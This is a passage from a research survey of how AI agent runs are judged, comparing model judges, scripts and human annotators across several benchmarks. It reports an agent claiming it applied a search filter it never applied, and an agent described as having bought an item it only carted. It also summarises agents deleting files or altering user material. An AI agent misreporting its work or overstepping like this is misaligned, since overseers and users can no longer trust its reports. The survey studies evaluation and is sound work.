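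### Using the summary to find the evidence

Reviewers miss many errors even with the full record, so a summary can help them without being complete. With the original Magentic-UI display, reviewers who had the full trajectory caught 54% of errors. If a summary kept the evidence for 80% of errors, its readers would match that rate by catching 68% of those. They may also save a lot of time.

A reviewer can avoid some of the loss by using the summary only to decide where to look, then judging from the original text. LongRCA Bench's annotators used model-written summaries this way.

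Zhang and colleagues built an automatic version called Root-Cause Trajectory Attribution (RCTA). It cuts the log into segments and has a model summarize each one and propose steps that may have caused the failure. RCTA combines the summaries into an outline of the whole run, then retrieves the original text of the most promising steps, along with any instruction one agent gave another. A model then compares these candidates with the task and the instructions to decide whether an error was already present in an instruction or appeared when an agent carried it out. It uses the summaries and outline as context and the original records as evidence. A separate check validates the answer's format and the sources it cites.

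To see which parts matter, the researchers removed one at a time and tested each version on the same 200 runs.

| Version of RCTA | Exact root-cause step found | Valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 56 | 194 |
| Evenly spaced excerpts instead of the summaries and selected steps | 44 | 183 |
| Without the earlier instructions | 49 | 194 |
| Without the backward comparison | 50 | 195 |
| Without the final check | 53 | 178 |

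Replacing the summaries and selected steps had the largest effect, but none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for four comparisons. Some of the drop from 56 to 44 may be unrelated to finding the right evidence, because the changed version also gave 11 fewer valid answers, and invalid answers count as wrong.

The test can't show whether returning to the original text helps, because no version relied on summaries alone. It also removed the summaries, outline and selected excerpts together, so their separate effects are unknown. The summaries and selection raised the share of runs with the correct step in the evidence, but the share of correct answers rose by less, so having the right passage doesn't guarantee a correct answer. Even the complete method misses the exact step in most runs. If the right step isn't a candidate in any summary, the final model can find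 it only if it is among the added instructions.

*From Scores to Process Evidence*, a keynote abstract from the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes a similar approach for human experts, called Automated Information Triage. Experts first define what the evaluation is meant to show, its success criteria and its milestones. Software and model judges then search the transcripts and the files the agent produced, and give reviewers a narrative of the run, its main decision points and links to the supporting evidence. The abstract draws on a case study in AI research and development but gives no accuracy figures. It leaves open whether the signals from the software and model judges are valid, whether they transfer to other tasks, and at what point help for the reviewer becomes automated judgment.

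### The missing test with human reviewers

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to judge the same agent runs from either a summary or the full trajectory. Participants in the Magentic-UI and Atlas studies always had access to the full record. *AgentGUI* (2026) measured how quickly and accurately eight people found facts in agent trajectories, but it compared two interfaces that exposed the same kinds of information. Some researchers have compared model judges that see only the agent's final reply with model judges that see more, but people may use a summary differently than models do.

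A direct test would need one group with no access to the trajectory, one with only the trajectory, and one with a summary linked to the trajectory. It would also need errors that the summary mentions, errors that it leaves out, and errors that it describes as successes. If the summary mentioned every error, the test would measure only how well people read summaries. Participants should rate their confidence, because reviewers have reason to ask for the trajectory only if they doubt that the summary is sufficient.

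## Benchmarks that compare model verdicts on success with expert labels

Many benchmark builders accept a model judge's verdict on whether a run succeeded. AgentRewardBench was the first benchmark built to test this practice on web agents. Lù and colleagues compared the verdicts of 12 judges with expert labels, and no judge had a precision above 70%.

### Lenient judges and strict scripts

Agents built on four models attempted 351 tasks from five test sets, ranging from shopping and forum posts to research on live websites and office work in business software. Six experts, all web-agent researchers, labelled the 1,302 resulting runs for success, side effects and repeated cycles of actions. The judge models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are weak evidence of how well current models judge.

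For comparison, the last row below gives scores for a simple rule that passes a run if the agent ended it by itself and fails it otherwise. These scores follow from the counts in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which found that 707 AgentRewardBench runs went over the step limit and that experts had labelled 94% of them as failures. The last row covers all 1,302 runs, while the others cover a test set of 1,106.

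| Source of the verdict | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most precise judge (GPT-4o) | 69.8% | 83.1% | 75.9% |
| Least precise judge (NNetNav, using Llama 3.3) | 52.5% | 82.4% | 64.1% |
| The test sets' own scripts | 83.8% | 55.9% | 67.1% |
| Pass any run that ended before the step limit | 52% | 88% | 66% |

The least precise judge read a summary of every page change and did no better than this rule.

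Lù and colleagues ranked the judges by precision with training data in mind. But only 27% of the runs succeeded, which lowers precision. If the test set had the same share of successes, the GPT-4o judge marked about 14% of the failed runs as successful and judged about 86% of all runs correctly.

The scripts made the opposite error and rejected almost half of the successful runs. In one case, an agent was asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. It answered in a full sentence that correctly named Acadia National Park, but the script accepted only the bare name. The effect on the published success rates is large. These are the rates on WebArena, one of the five test sets, with 76 to 78 runs per agent:

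| Agent | Experts | GPT-4o judge | Script |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

Both the script and the judge rank Qwen above GPT-4o, while the experts put GPT-4o nine points ahead. The judge overestimated Qwen's success rate by 19 points but Llama's by only 5. If the judge's error rates were the same for every agent, it would have overestimated Llama's success rate more, because Llama had more failures to misjudge. Correcting these success rates would therefore require separate error rates for each agent.

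Many of the judge's mistakes came from accepting the agent's account of what it had done. In one run, an agent repeatedly failed to apply a search filter and then wrote that it had applied it. The judge repeated the claim and passed the run. In another, the user asked the agent to buy the cheapest cereal with a cartoon character on the box. The agent only put the cereal in the cart, but the judge wrote that the agent had bought it.

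Judges were much worse at spotting side effects. With the page's text structure as input, GPT-4o mini found 71% of the runs that experts had flagged for side effects, but its precision was 7%, so about 13 of every 14 flags were wrong. A safety team could use such a judge to narrow down which runs people review, but not to estimate how often agents cause side effects.

### What a judge's score predicts

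The figures for phone agents look much better. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, collected 931 runs from six Android test sets as MobileJudgeBench. They paired each of six judging methods with each of five models, and the resulting 30 judges had accuracies between 76.4% and 90.9%. The best used Gemini 3 Flash and the simplest method, which shows the model the task, the actions and up to 48 evenly spaced screenshots.

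Some of the apparent improvement comes from the higher share of successful runs in MobileJudgeBench (53%, against 27% in AgentRewardBench). The best judge on MobileJudgeBench had a precision of 88% and marked about 15% of failed runs as successful. At AgentRewardBench's success rate, its precision would be about 70%, no better than GPT-4o's. It recognized more of the successes than GPT-4o (96% against 83%), but its false-positive rate was about the same. The tasks differ, so this is only a rough comparison of the two generations of judges.

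The best judge also matched the final labels more often than annotators matched each other (88.4%), but this doesn't make it more accurate than a person. If annotators err independently, 88.4% agreement means each is right about 94% of the time.

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a judge's score on their benchmark predicts how well it ranks agents. For each judge, they ranked 24 combinations of agent and test set by the judge's success rates and again by the rates based on human labels. They compared the two rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means the same order. Judges with a higher F1 ranked the combinations more accurately (a correlation of 0.90 across the 30 judges), but precision did not predict ranking accuracy (a correlation of 0.00).

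One judge based on Qwen2.5-VL passed nearly all the successful runs and about 40% of the failed ones. It overstated agents' success rates, with an average error of 17 points, but still ranked the agents well, with a correlation of 0.92. A judge based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 was correct on 91% of the runs it passed, but it rejected a third of the successful runs, and its correlation was only 0.69. A lenient judge can still work for a leaderboard if it inflates every agent's score by a similar amount. AgentRewardBench's focus on precision is therefore better suited to training than to ranking agents.

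The 24 combinations were also fairly easy to rank, since their success rates ranged from 14% to 89%. Developers more often want to compare two versions of one agent with success rates a few points apart, and a judge that ranks the 24 combinations correctly could still get that comparison wrong.

The researchers trained a small phone agent with reinforcement learning on AndroidWorld, one of the six test sets, varying only the source of the reward.

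| Source of the reward | Accuracy on AndroidWorld | Agent's best success rate | At the final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| AndroidWorld's script | 94.6% | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini judge | 92.2% | 30.2% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 judge | 88.8% | 27.9% | 25.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL judge | 88.8% | 26.4% | 25.9% |

More accurate rewards produced better agents. The GPT-5.2 and Qwen judges were equally accurate, but GPT-5.2 made fewer false passes, and the agent trained with it reached a slightly higher peak score. Wang and colleagues call this result suggestive because the two agents had equal scores at the end of training. The script had an advantage as a reward source because the researchers also used it to score the trained agents. The reported computing time implies one training run per reward source, so chance differences between runs could explain the smaller gaps between agents.

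The 94.6% accuracy of AndroidWorld's script also limits how far AgentRewardBench's findings about scripts can be generalized. AndroidWorld's script inspects the state of the phone, so an unusually worded answer matters less. Scripts undercount success when they accept only one exact form of a correct result, which is a fixable flaw in the particular check.

### Changing the prompt or the model

Both the model and the method affect accuracy. Across all 30 judges, the method explained 49% of the variation and the model 21%. Without the two weakest methods, the model explained 49% and the method 11%, though Wang and colleagues point out that they chose which methods to exclude after seeing the results. Still, the simple method came first or close to first with every model, so a more elaborate procedure isn't necessarily worth using.

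Using several prompts with the same model also provides little independent checking. The researchers looked for runs that at least four of the five existing methods misjudged, and found 48 for GPT-5-mini and 78 for Qwen2.5-VL. If the methods' errors were independent, their published accuracies would predict about three such runs for GPT-5-mini and four for Qwen2.5-VL.

The two models tended to make opposite errors. GPT-5-mini misjudged 48 runs, and in 30 of them it rejected a success, often because the last screenshot no longer showed the completed task. Qwen misjudged 78 runs, and in 71 of them it accepted a failure, for example when an agent chose a parking lot that wasn't the nearest. The models had only 22 misjudged runs in common. Pairing them would therefore catch many errors that a second prompt would miss, but someone would still have to decide which model was right when they disagreed.

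### A stricter judge and its effect on human labels

Rosset and colleagues tried to build a better judge for web tasks, the Universal Verifier. It writes its criteria from the task alone, so that it can't tailor them to what the agent did. It then rates every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, examines the most relevant ones, scores the criteria and looks separately for side effects. Judging one run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

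The verifier gives an outcome verdict and a process score. The outcome verdict is a yes or no on whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. The process score is the points earned divided by the points available, and the researchers count 0.8 or more as a pass. An agent that does everything right but is blocked by a login wall can pass on process and fail on outcome.

One expert developed the verifier over three weeks and 32 experiments. Its κ with human outcome labels rose from near zero to about 0.7, and better criteria accounted for roughly half of the gain. Early versions applied requirements that the user had not set. For example, one user asked for a concert and some songs by its performers, and the verifier failed a run that found both because it did not also give ticket prices and web links. Agreement on process was always lower than agreement on outcome. A coding agent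 that started without the expert's prompts reached a κ of about 0.55 in a day.

The verifier's best published results, including a false-positive rate of 1%, come from the same 140 runs the expert used to tune it. A separate set of 106 runs is a better test. Two outside annotators labelled each run, then read the verifier's reasoning and could change their labels. The table shows κ before and after they read the reasoning.

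| Comparison | Before reading the verdict | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verifier and annotators, outcome | 0.39 | 0.63 |
| Two annotators, outcome | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Verifier and annotators, process | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Two annotators, process | 0.45 | 0.40 |

The paper's main claim is that the verifier agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. The figures support this for process, but for outcome they support it only with the labels people gave after reading the verifier's answer. On the labels they gave before reading it, two people agreed with each other considerably more than the verifier agreed with them.

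It is hard to say which set of labels is more accurate. Annotators changed 34 outcome labels, 31 of them from success to failure. One annotator said they had credited an agent's list of services at a UPS location because it sounded right, then found that none of the screenshots showed those services. The verifier helped correct that error, but some annotators may have anchored on its answer. A neutral third reader could settle the disputed cases.

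The same team had an expert review 30 AgentRewardBench runs that the original annotators had labelled successful and that had ended within the step limit. The expert disputed 8 of the labels. In one of these runs, the user wanted the item whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but the agent chose one with a phone screenshot. With only 30 runs reviewed, the true share of disputed labels could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. The expert also applied the team's own guidelines, and reviewed only runs labelled successful, which meant the check could lower the success rate but not raise it. Still, some of the apparent errors in AgentRewardBench scores may be disagreements about what counts as success.

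A stronger model didn't remove these disagreements. On the tuning set, the verifier's outcome κ was 0.53 with GPT-4o and between 0.68 and 0.72 with the later OpenAI models o3, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which showed no clear order. The labels or the verifier's design may limit agreement at that level.

### Judges that can inspect the environment

A judge that reads only the record can't tell whether a file contains what the agent claimed. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests judges that can check such claims with tools. It includes 516 runs covering web research, file and database work, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, the researchers replayed the agent's actions to restore the final state, then let the judge use tools to examine it. For research tasks, the judge could search the web.

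| Judge | F1 without tools | F1 with tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, low reasoning effort | 59.0% | 72.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 64.5% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.1% | not tested |

Tools added about 13 points for both models, far more than the variation of one or two points between repeated runs. The benefit depended heavily on the task, with GPT-5-mini gaining 31 points on slide presentations but less than 2 on one type of database. Gemini 3 Pro without tools still beat GPT-5-mini with them, so the choice of model can matter as much as access to the environment. More reasoning didn't reliably help, as GPT-5-mini with tools scored 76.0% at medium effort and 73.8% at high.

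F1 makes these scores hard to interpret. If half of the runs succeeded, as the sampling method suggests for files, databases and office software, a judge that passed every run would have an F1 of 67%. GPT-5-mini's 45% on slides without tools could be the result of caution rather than bad guessing, since a judge that rejects most runs for lack of evidence also gets a low F1. Tools may help partly by giving such a judge enough evidence to pass a run. Separate figures for successful and failed runs would show how much of the gain from tools came from each.

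Most of the reference labels come from human annotation or from scripts whose results people checked. For 27 of the research runs, the labels come from a majority vote of six models, so a judge that makes the same mistakes as those models would score too high on those runs. Inspection checks the final state, so it can miss what happened along the way, such as an agent sending data elsewhere, and the judge still needs the record of the run.

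Some benchmarks use a model judge only for what a script can't check. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) checks coding agents for 11 kinds of misbehaviour. Scripts detect seven, such as deleting files, by comparing the code and files before and after the agent's run. A model judge reads the log for the other four: reading the wrong files, changing the environment unnecessarily, wasting resources and failing to complete the task.

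The benchmark's headline figures therefore rest on different kinds of evidence. A script detected that agents altered material supplied by the user in up to 50.5% of cases. A judge concluded that they failed to read files correctly in up to 98.5% of cases and compromised the environment in up to 53%. The rule for reading files is also strict. An agent breaks it by missing a file on a fixed list or by opening one unnecessarily, so a high failure rate partly depends on which files are on the list.

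The verdict on whether the agent completed the task is the broadest of the four because the judge has to consider the whole log. On code-writing tasks, the judge put the failure rate at 1% for Claude Code and 71% for Agno, another agent framework, running GPT-5. Judge errors are unlikely to explain a gap that wide, but they could easily explain the difference between 9.5% and 10.3% for two models in the same framework.

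### Small validation studies inside benchmark papers

Papers that introduce a new agent benchmark often include a short study in which their judge agrees closely with people. Others later tested the judge from one such benchmark, WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites. Rosset and colleagues report that the original check covered 300 tasks and found 85.3% agreement and a κ of 0.70, the same κ as between annotators. A later comparison put the judge at 78.7%. On the two sets of runs that Rosset and colleagues used, a GPT-4o version of the judge was right 67% and 48% of the time, with κ values of 0.31 and 0.13.

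The original result may still be right, because the later tests used different agents, tasks and models, and the lowest score comes from labels that annotators gave after reading a rival judge's reasoning. But a judge's error rates can differ between agents, so agreement measured on one agent's runs may not hold for another's.

In the MobileJudgeBench study, two people sorted 30 judge errors into seven defined categories and agreed on 29, for a κ of 0.96. This is good evidence that people can apply the categories consistently, although with only 30 cases the true agreement could be as low as 83%. Clear definitions can also lead two people to choose the same category even if the error had a different cause.

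AgentRewardBench, like LongRCA Bench, has only one annotator for most runs. Its published agreement of 89.3% comes from a second annotator's labels for one agent's runs on one of the five test sets. If both annotators marked runs successful at the same rate as the final labels, κ is about 0.78. This agreement may not hold for the long office tasks, where success depends on more conditions. MobileJudgeBench has two to four annotators for every run, so its 88.4% agreement is more informative, though slightly lower.

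### Running the judge again, or running another judge

Model judges can give different verdicts on the same run, even at a temperature of zero, which is meant to remove random variation. Wang and colleagues tested their simple judge three times on 100 runs with each of five models, and the standard deviation of the scores ranged from 0 to 4 points depending on the model. Rosset and colleagues found that their verifier's κ varied from 0.64 to 0.71 with identical prompts, mainly because the verifier wrote different criteria each time. Several of the improvements they tested were smaller than this 0.07 difference.

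A judge's accuracy can stay the same across two readings of the same runs even when its individual verdicts change. If it judges 90% of runs correctly each time, it may have made the same mistakes twice, or it may have changed its verdict on up to 20% of the runs. These changes may matter little when comparing agents, because many of them cancel out, but they matter a great deal when deciding whether one particular run was safe. Taking the majority verdict from several readings reduces this variation but does not remove any consistent bias.

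Using a different judge changes the results far more than running the same judge again. Rosset and colleagues applied their verifier to runs that each benchmark's own judge had already scored. The runs came from Fara-7B (a small Microsoft model) and an agent based on GPT-5.

| Test set | Agent | Success rate, benchmark's own judge | Success rate, Universal Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | Fara-7B | 74.6% | 37.9% |
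| WebVoyager | GPT-5 | 90.6% | 71.0% |
| Online-Mind2Web | Fara-7B | 32.2% | 15.8% |
| Online-Mind2Web | GPT-5 | 62.0% | 48.6% |
| WebTailBench | Fara-7B | 39.6% | 23.2% |
| WebTailBench | GPT-5 | 62.5% | 39.9% |

GPT-5 scores higher on all three test sets with both judges, but the size of its lead depends on the judge. On WebVoyager, it leads by 16 points with one judge and 33 with the other. On WebTailBench, it leads by 17 points with the stricter judge and 23 with the other.

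Annotators labeled 106 of Fara-7B's runs on Online-Mind2Web, but their labels don't settle whether the benchmark's own judge or the verifier is right. The published error rates imply that the annotators passed about 28% of these runs before reading the verifier's reasoning, close to the 32% that the benchmark's judge passed. After reading it, they passed about 16%, almost exactly the verifier's rate.

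## Benchmarks that ask model judges to label steps and locate errors

A judge can correctly decide that a run failed without identifying the step where it went wrong. In LongRCA Bench, the best automatic method found the exact root-cause step in 24.1% of failed runs. In OSWorld-Pro, the best judge scored 82.0 on step labels, compared with 95.4 for a second human reader. When estimating how much of each task the agent had completed, though, the same judge came within three points of that reader.

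### Two benchmarks from 2025

Who&When contains 184 failed runs by teams of agents. An algorithm assembled the teams for 126 of them, and people designed the teams for the other 58. A judge has to name the agent responsible and the step with the earliest decisive error, and each answer counts as correct only if it matches the reference label exactly. The runs are short, with a median of ten steps.

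The benchmark came with three simple methods that later papers still use for comparison. A model can read the whole log in one prompt, scan it step by step, or repeatedly choose which half contains the error. Zhang and colleagues ran these and two newer methods on Who&When with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and the five methods found the right step in 30.4 to 36.4% of runs. RCTA, the method that uses summaries to select original records, reached 41.8%. All these figures come from one model, so a stronger one may do better.

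*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests a broader task, finding and classifying every error in a log. Its 148 logs contain 841 labelled errors. Most of the logs come from GAIA, a set of research questions, and the rest from SWE-bench, a set of software bugs to fix. The judge gives each error a location and one of about 20 categories, such as "formatting error" or "goal deviation". The benchmark scores categories and locations separately, and also gives a joint score for getting both right.

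| Judge | Location, GAIA | Joint, GAIA | Joint, SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54.6% | 18.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.2% | 10.0% | 0% |
| o3 | 53.5% | 9.2% | logs too long |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20.4% | 4.7% | logs too long |
| GPT-4.1 | 10.7% | 2.8% | 0% |

The paper gives the best model's overall score as 11%, which seems to be the simple average of 18.3 and 5.0. About four fifths of the logs come from GAIA, so averaging over all logs would give about 15.5%.

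Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly categorized a third of the errors it located on GAIA. Some of these category mistakes are debatable. In one log, the agent wrote that it would call the search agent, but its code only printed the request. The annotators called this a tool selection error. A judge could reasonably choose "task orchestration error" instead, and it would get no credit for that error when location and category are scored together, even though it found the right place.

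More reasoning also improved location accuracy more than joint accuracy. At low, medium and high reasoning effort, o3's location accuracy was 33.1%, 37.3% and 53.5%. Its joint accuracy was 7.1%, 10.4% and 9.2%, peaking at medium effort, although the paper's text describes all three of its accuracy measures as falling when effort is reduced.

The 841 errors also vary greatly in importance. Formatting errors and ignored instructions make up 42% of them, and annotators rated about 44% of that group as low impact. To provoke errors in the coding runs, the researchers gave the agent extra rules, such as a limit on output length. The published scores don't separate minor errors from serious ones, so a low score doesn't show how many serious errors a judge missed.

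The labels are less certain than the paper's check suggests. Reviewers changed about 5% of the spans (logged steps) they re-examined, which Deshpande and colleagues take as a sign of high agreement, but most spans contain no error. If nearly all the changes were to spans with errors, reviewers changed roughly one in six of those. They may also have been lenient because they were checking existing labels, as in the ATBench audit.

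Judges did better at rating whole logs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a joint accuracy of 4.7% on GAIA, but its ratings had an average correlation of 0.74 with people's, the highest of any model on those logs. This average includes a perfect correlation for security, which even the weakest model achieved, probably because the security ratings hardly varied. The other correlations, for reliability, following instructions and planning, average 0.64.

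The scores on Patronus AI's *TRAIL* leaderboard are weak evidence of how current models perform, because in August 2026 every entry still dated from May 2025. The summary at the top of the leaderboard also lists Gemini 2.5 Pro's results under Llama 4 Maverick, whose joint accuracy in the full table is zero.

### Labelling every step

For OSWorld-Pro, Wang and colleagues gave the judge a whole run in one request, with the list of subgoals and, for every step, a screenshot, the agent's reasoning and its action. Only OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accepted requests this large, so the test compares three sizes of one model, Sol, Terra and Luna. The judge had to give each step the same four labels as the annotators.

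In the scoring, a feasibility label counts only if the judge named the right subgoal, a progress label only if the feasibility label was right, and a completion label only if the progress label was right. The table compares the best judge, GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum reasoning effort, with the reviewer who labelled each run without seeing the annotator's answers. The first four rows are macro-F1 scores.

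| Measure | Second human reader | Best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoal targeted | 98.4 | 97.0 |
| Subgoal feasible | 91.6 | 61.9 |
| Progress made | 94.1 | 74.7 |
| Subgoal completed | 97.6 | 94.3 |
| Mean of the four | 95.4 | 82.0 |
| Subgoals with the right final status | 95.6 | 94.1 |
| Task score (100 minus the average error) | 96.0 | 93.0 |

The chain keeps one mistake from counting four times, but it also inflates the completion score. If the judge misses a completed subgoal because it sees no progress at that step, the step drops out of the completion score. The completion score of 94.3 covers only steps that the judge had already labelled correctly in the three earlier respects, which rough estimates from the published figures suggest are about two thirds of all steps.

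#### Infeasible subgoals

The judge usually failed to recognize when a subgoal was infeasible. People marked the targeted subgoal as infeasible at 15.3% of steps, while the judge did so at 5.1%. The macro-F1 of 61.9 implies that both applied the label to the same steps about 3% of the time. The judge therefore found about a fifth of the infeasible steps, and more than a third of its "infeasible" labels were wrong. By the same calculation, the second human reader found about 86% of the infeasible steps.

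This failure would not have been visible from accuracy alone. The judge labeled feasibility correctly at about 86% of steps, but labeling every subgoal feasible would have been correct at 84.7%.

More reasoning made the judge worse at judging feasibility. With reasoning turned off, GPT-5.6 Sol marked 9.7% of steps as infeasible and scored 67.5. At maximum effort, it marked 5.1% and scored 61.9. Its score for judging completion, however, rose from 67.8 to 94.3 with more reasoning. Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning leads the judge to overestimate feasibility. This may be because a model that reasons longer thinks of more workarounds that could still succeed.

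Some of the gap may also come from the instructions. Under the annotators' guidelines, a substitute for a missing file doesn't normally make a subgoal feasible, and checking finished work usually doesn't count as progress. The judge's published prompt includes neither rule, only an instruction to decide whether each subgoal is feasible, progressing and completed. A judge that counts such checking as progress would therefore be marked wrong under a rule missing from its prompt. In Yang and colleagues' study of work reports, detailed instructions helped GPT-6 Astra find more false claims. A similar test on OSWorld-Pro would show how much of the gap comes from the missing rules.

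#### Progress

The progress labels matter because the paper uses them to compare agents. A macro-F1 of 74.7 means the judge was wrong at roughly a fifth of the steps that counted, or about ten steps in an average run. The paper reports that clicks advanced a subgoal 86.3% of the time for Claude Opus 4.7 and 92.5% of the time for Opus 4.8, and suggests that Anthropic trained the newer model specifically to use a pointer. A slight difference in how the judge treated the two agents' steps could produce that six-point gap, but it is less likely to explain the much larger change in dragging and moving the pointer, from 41.0% to 74.3%.

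### How step errors disappear from the total

A judge that mislabels so many steps can still estimate the total well because a subgoal counts as completed if the judge marks it completed at any step. Suppose an agent saves a file at step 20, but the judge marks it saved at step 24 and labels steps 15 to 19 as making no progress. The judge has several step labels wrong but still correctly counts the subgoal as completed.

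Mistakes about different subgoals can also cancel out. If a judge reviewing ten subgoals misses one that was completed and credits one that wasn't, it gets two wrong but still reports the right share completed.

In OSWorld-Pro, this second effect seems to have been small. The judge got the final status of 5.9% of subgoals wrong, and its estimate of the share of subgoals completed was off by an average of 7.0 percentage points per task. If these subgoal errors had often cancelled out, the second figure should have been clearly lower than the first. It can be higher because tasks with few subgoals count as much as tasks with many. Most of the step errors therefore disappeared when step labels became subgoal verdicts.

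The judge's score of 93.0 and the human reader's score of 96.0 correspond to average errors of 7 and 4 points per task, so the judge's error is 75% larger.

The main leaderboard scores agents by the share of tasks in which they completed every feasible subgoal, a stricter measure than the one in this test. People decide which subgoals are feasible, so the judge's weakest label has less influence. But a single wrong completion verdict can change the result for the whole task. If the judge's errors on subgoals were independent, it would get every subgoal right in about 57% of tasks. Clustered errors would raise that share, but the top five agents' scores are within three points of each other, from 74.8% to 77.7%.

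Wang and colleagues also considered whether the judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, favours its own outputs, and were reassured that it ranked itself below four Claude models. However, the three GPT-5.6 models have the three highest scores for the share of feasible subgoals completed, at 92.8 to 93.2%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7 at 91.0%. This lead could be real, for instance if the GPT-5.6 agents often miss just one subgoal in a task. Human labels for a sample of each agent's runs could rule out favouritism more convincingly than the ranking does.

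A team might accept such a judge because it is cheap. Labelling all 305 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort cost about $250, while people spent more than 5,000 hours on the annotations. Luna, the smallest model, cost about $15 and gave the right final status for 91.2% of subgoals, compared with 94.1% for Sol. Luna may be good enough for a rough measure of how far agents get, but its progress labels, which scored 52.8, are much less useful.

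### Naming the root cause

A root cause gives the judge no such room for error, because there is one answer per run and nothing to average. On the full LongRCA Bench with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the six methods had these results:

| Method | Exact step | Within five steps | Right role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole log in one prompt | 7.6% | 19.9% | 26.2% |
| Step by step | 5.3% | 16.9% | 22.2% |
| Repeated halving | 3.4% | 13.3% | 23.0% |
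| ECHO (layered context and voting) | 13.2% | 24.7% | 27.5% |
| FALAT (traces dependencies between steps) | 2.8% | 12.5% | 19.0% |
| RCTA | 24.1% | 37.4% | 51.1% |

Errors compound with repeated halving, because a log of 145 steps takes about seven halvings and any wrong choice makes the method fail. If every choice were equally hard, a final score of 3.4% would mean that the model chose the correct half about 62% of the time.

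The scores for identifying the responsible role are even less impressive. Always blaming the role most often at fault in each type of task would be right 40.3% of the time, and only RCTA did better. This rule has an advantage because it uses the benchmark's own labels to find the most common role, but the comparison still shows that the five older methods gave little useful information about who was responsible.

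#### Stronger models

Zhang and colleagues also tested five models on LongRCA-Mini, a fixed sample of 200 runs, 40 from each of the five sources. Travel planning makes up 60% of the full set and has some of the lowest scores, so results on the two sets aren't directly comparable. The table gives the share of runs in which each model found the exact step.

| Model | Whole log in one prompt | Best of the five older methods | RCTA |
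|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 3.5% | 11.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 7.5% | 13.0% | 27.0% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 11.5% | 18.0% | 28.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17.0% | 18.5% | 30.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.0% | 20.5% | 31.5% |

With the whole log in one prompt, GPT-5.6 Sol found more than twice as many root causes as DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With RCTA, the four stronger models scored within 4.5 points of each other, a spread that could be due to chance in a sample of 200. DeepSeek-V4-Flash with RCTA beat every other model when they used an older method, so organizing the evidence mattered more here than choosing a stronger model.

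The team that built the benchmark also developed RCTA, which follows detailed rules for borderline cases, such as whether to blame a faulty instruction or the agent that carried it out. RCTA may therefore suit the benchmark's labels better than methods designed for other datasets do. It beat the best older method by about five points on Who&When, compared with eleven on the full LongRCA Bench.

In 56 of the 200 runs, none of the 24 pairings of the six methods with the four stronger models found the reference step. With that many attempts per run, some of the matches in the other 144 runs must have been lucky. The 56 runs probably include some very hard cases and some with a doubtful reference label, but the scores don't show which are which.

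RCTA's answers also varied between attempts. The researchers tried it three times on 30 runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and it found 8, 9 and 13 root causes. Any two attempts named the same step in only 50 to 57% of runs. A developer could use it twice on a run and treat disagreement as a warning.

#### Comparison with human annotators

Pairs of annotators chose the same step in 40.3% of cases, which makes 24.1% look less poor. When Zhang and colleagues scored RCTA against randomly chosen annotators' labels, it matched 23.5% of the time on average, a little more than half the rate at which two people agreed. If answers within five steps count as matches, RCTA agreed with a person 36.2% of the time, and two people agreed 50.3% of the time.

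A future judge could score well above 40.3%, and such a score wouldn't mean the benchmark was flawed. If each annotator is right about 63% of the time, as their agreement suggests, a judge that always found the true step would match each of them that often. It would match the final labels more often, because experts settled the disagreements.

The comparison puts the automatic methods at a slight disadvantage, because they had only the task and the log. Annotators also saw the source benchmark's verdict on the run, which could reveal the requirement the agent had missed.

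### Errors that judges flag and people accept

*Counsel* (Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues, 2026) showed people the errors that model judges had flagged and asked whether they agreed, instead of comparing the judges' answers with existing labels. It used 225 runs from two benchmarks, one for customer service and one for data analysis. The judges were GPT-OSS-120B, at low and high reasoning effort, and Qwen3-235B. They examined each step separately and briefly explained each error they flagged.

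Three experienced data scientists then gave each flag one of three labels:

- "Spot on" means that the step contains an error and the explanation is right.
- "Poor reasoning but correct location" means that the step contains an error but the explanation is wrong or inadequate.
- "Should not have flagged" means that there is no error at that step.

Annotators accepted the location of about 88% of the strongest judge's flags and the explanation of about 65%. If both figures are shares of all its flags, about 23% of the flags pointed to a real error but gave a poor reason, and about 12% were false alarms. More capable models and higher reasoning effort both increased agreement with the annotators.

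Wrong explanations matter if someone acts on them. In the refund run, a judge might correctly flag the script at step 3 but give the reason as a missing check for duplicate rows. A developer who followed that explanation would add the check and still get a total that mixes dollars and euros.

The 88% measures precision but not recall, because annotators reviewed only the errors that judges had flagged and never saw runs in which no judge had flagged anything. A judge that reported only the most obvious errors could score 88% while missing most of the others. TRAIL and LongRCA Bench penalize missed errors, which is one reason their scores are much lower.

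Annotators also read the judge's explanation before deciding, so they may have anchored on it. They agreed well on the 15 runs that all three labelled (Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to κ, was 0.78), but this can't rule out anchoring.

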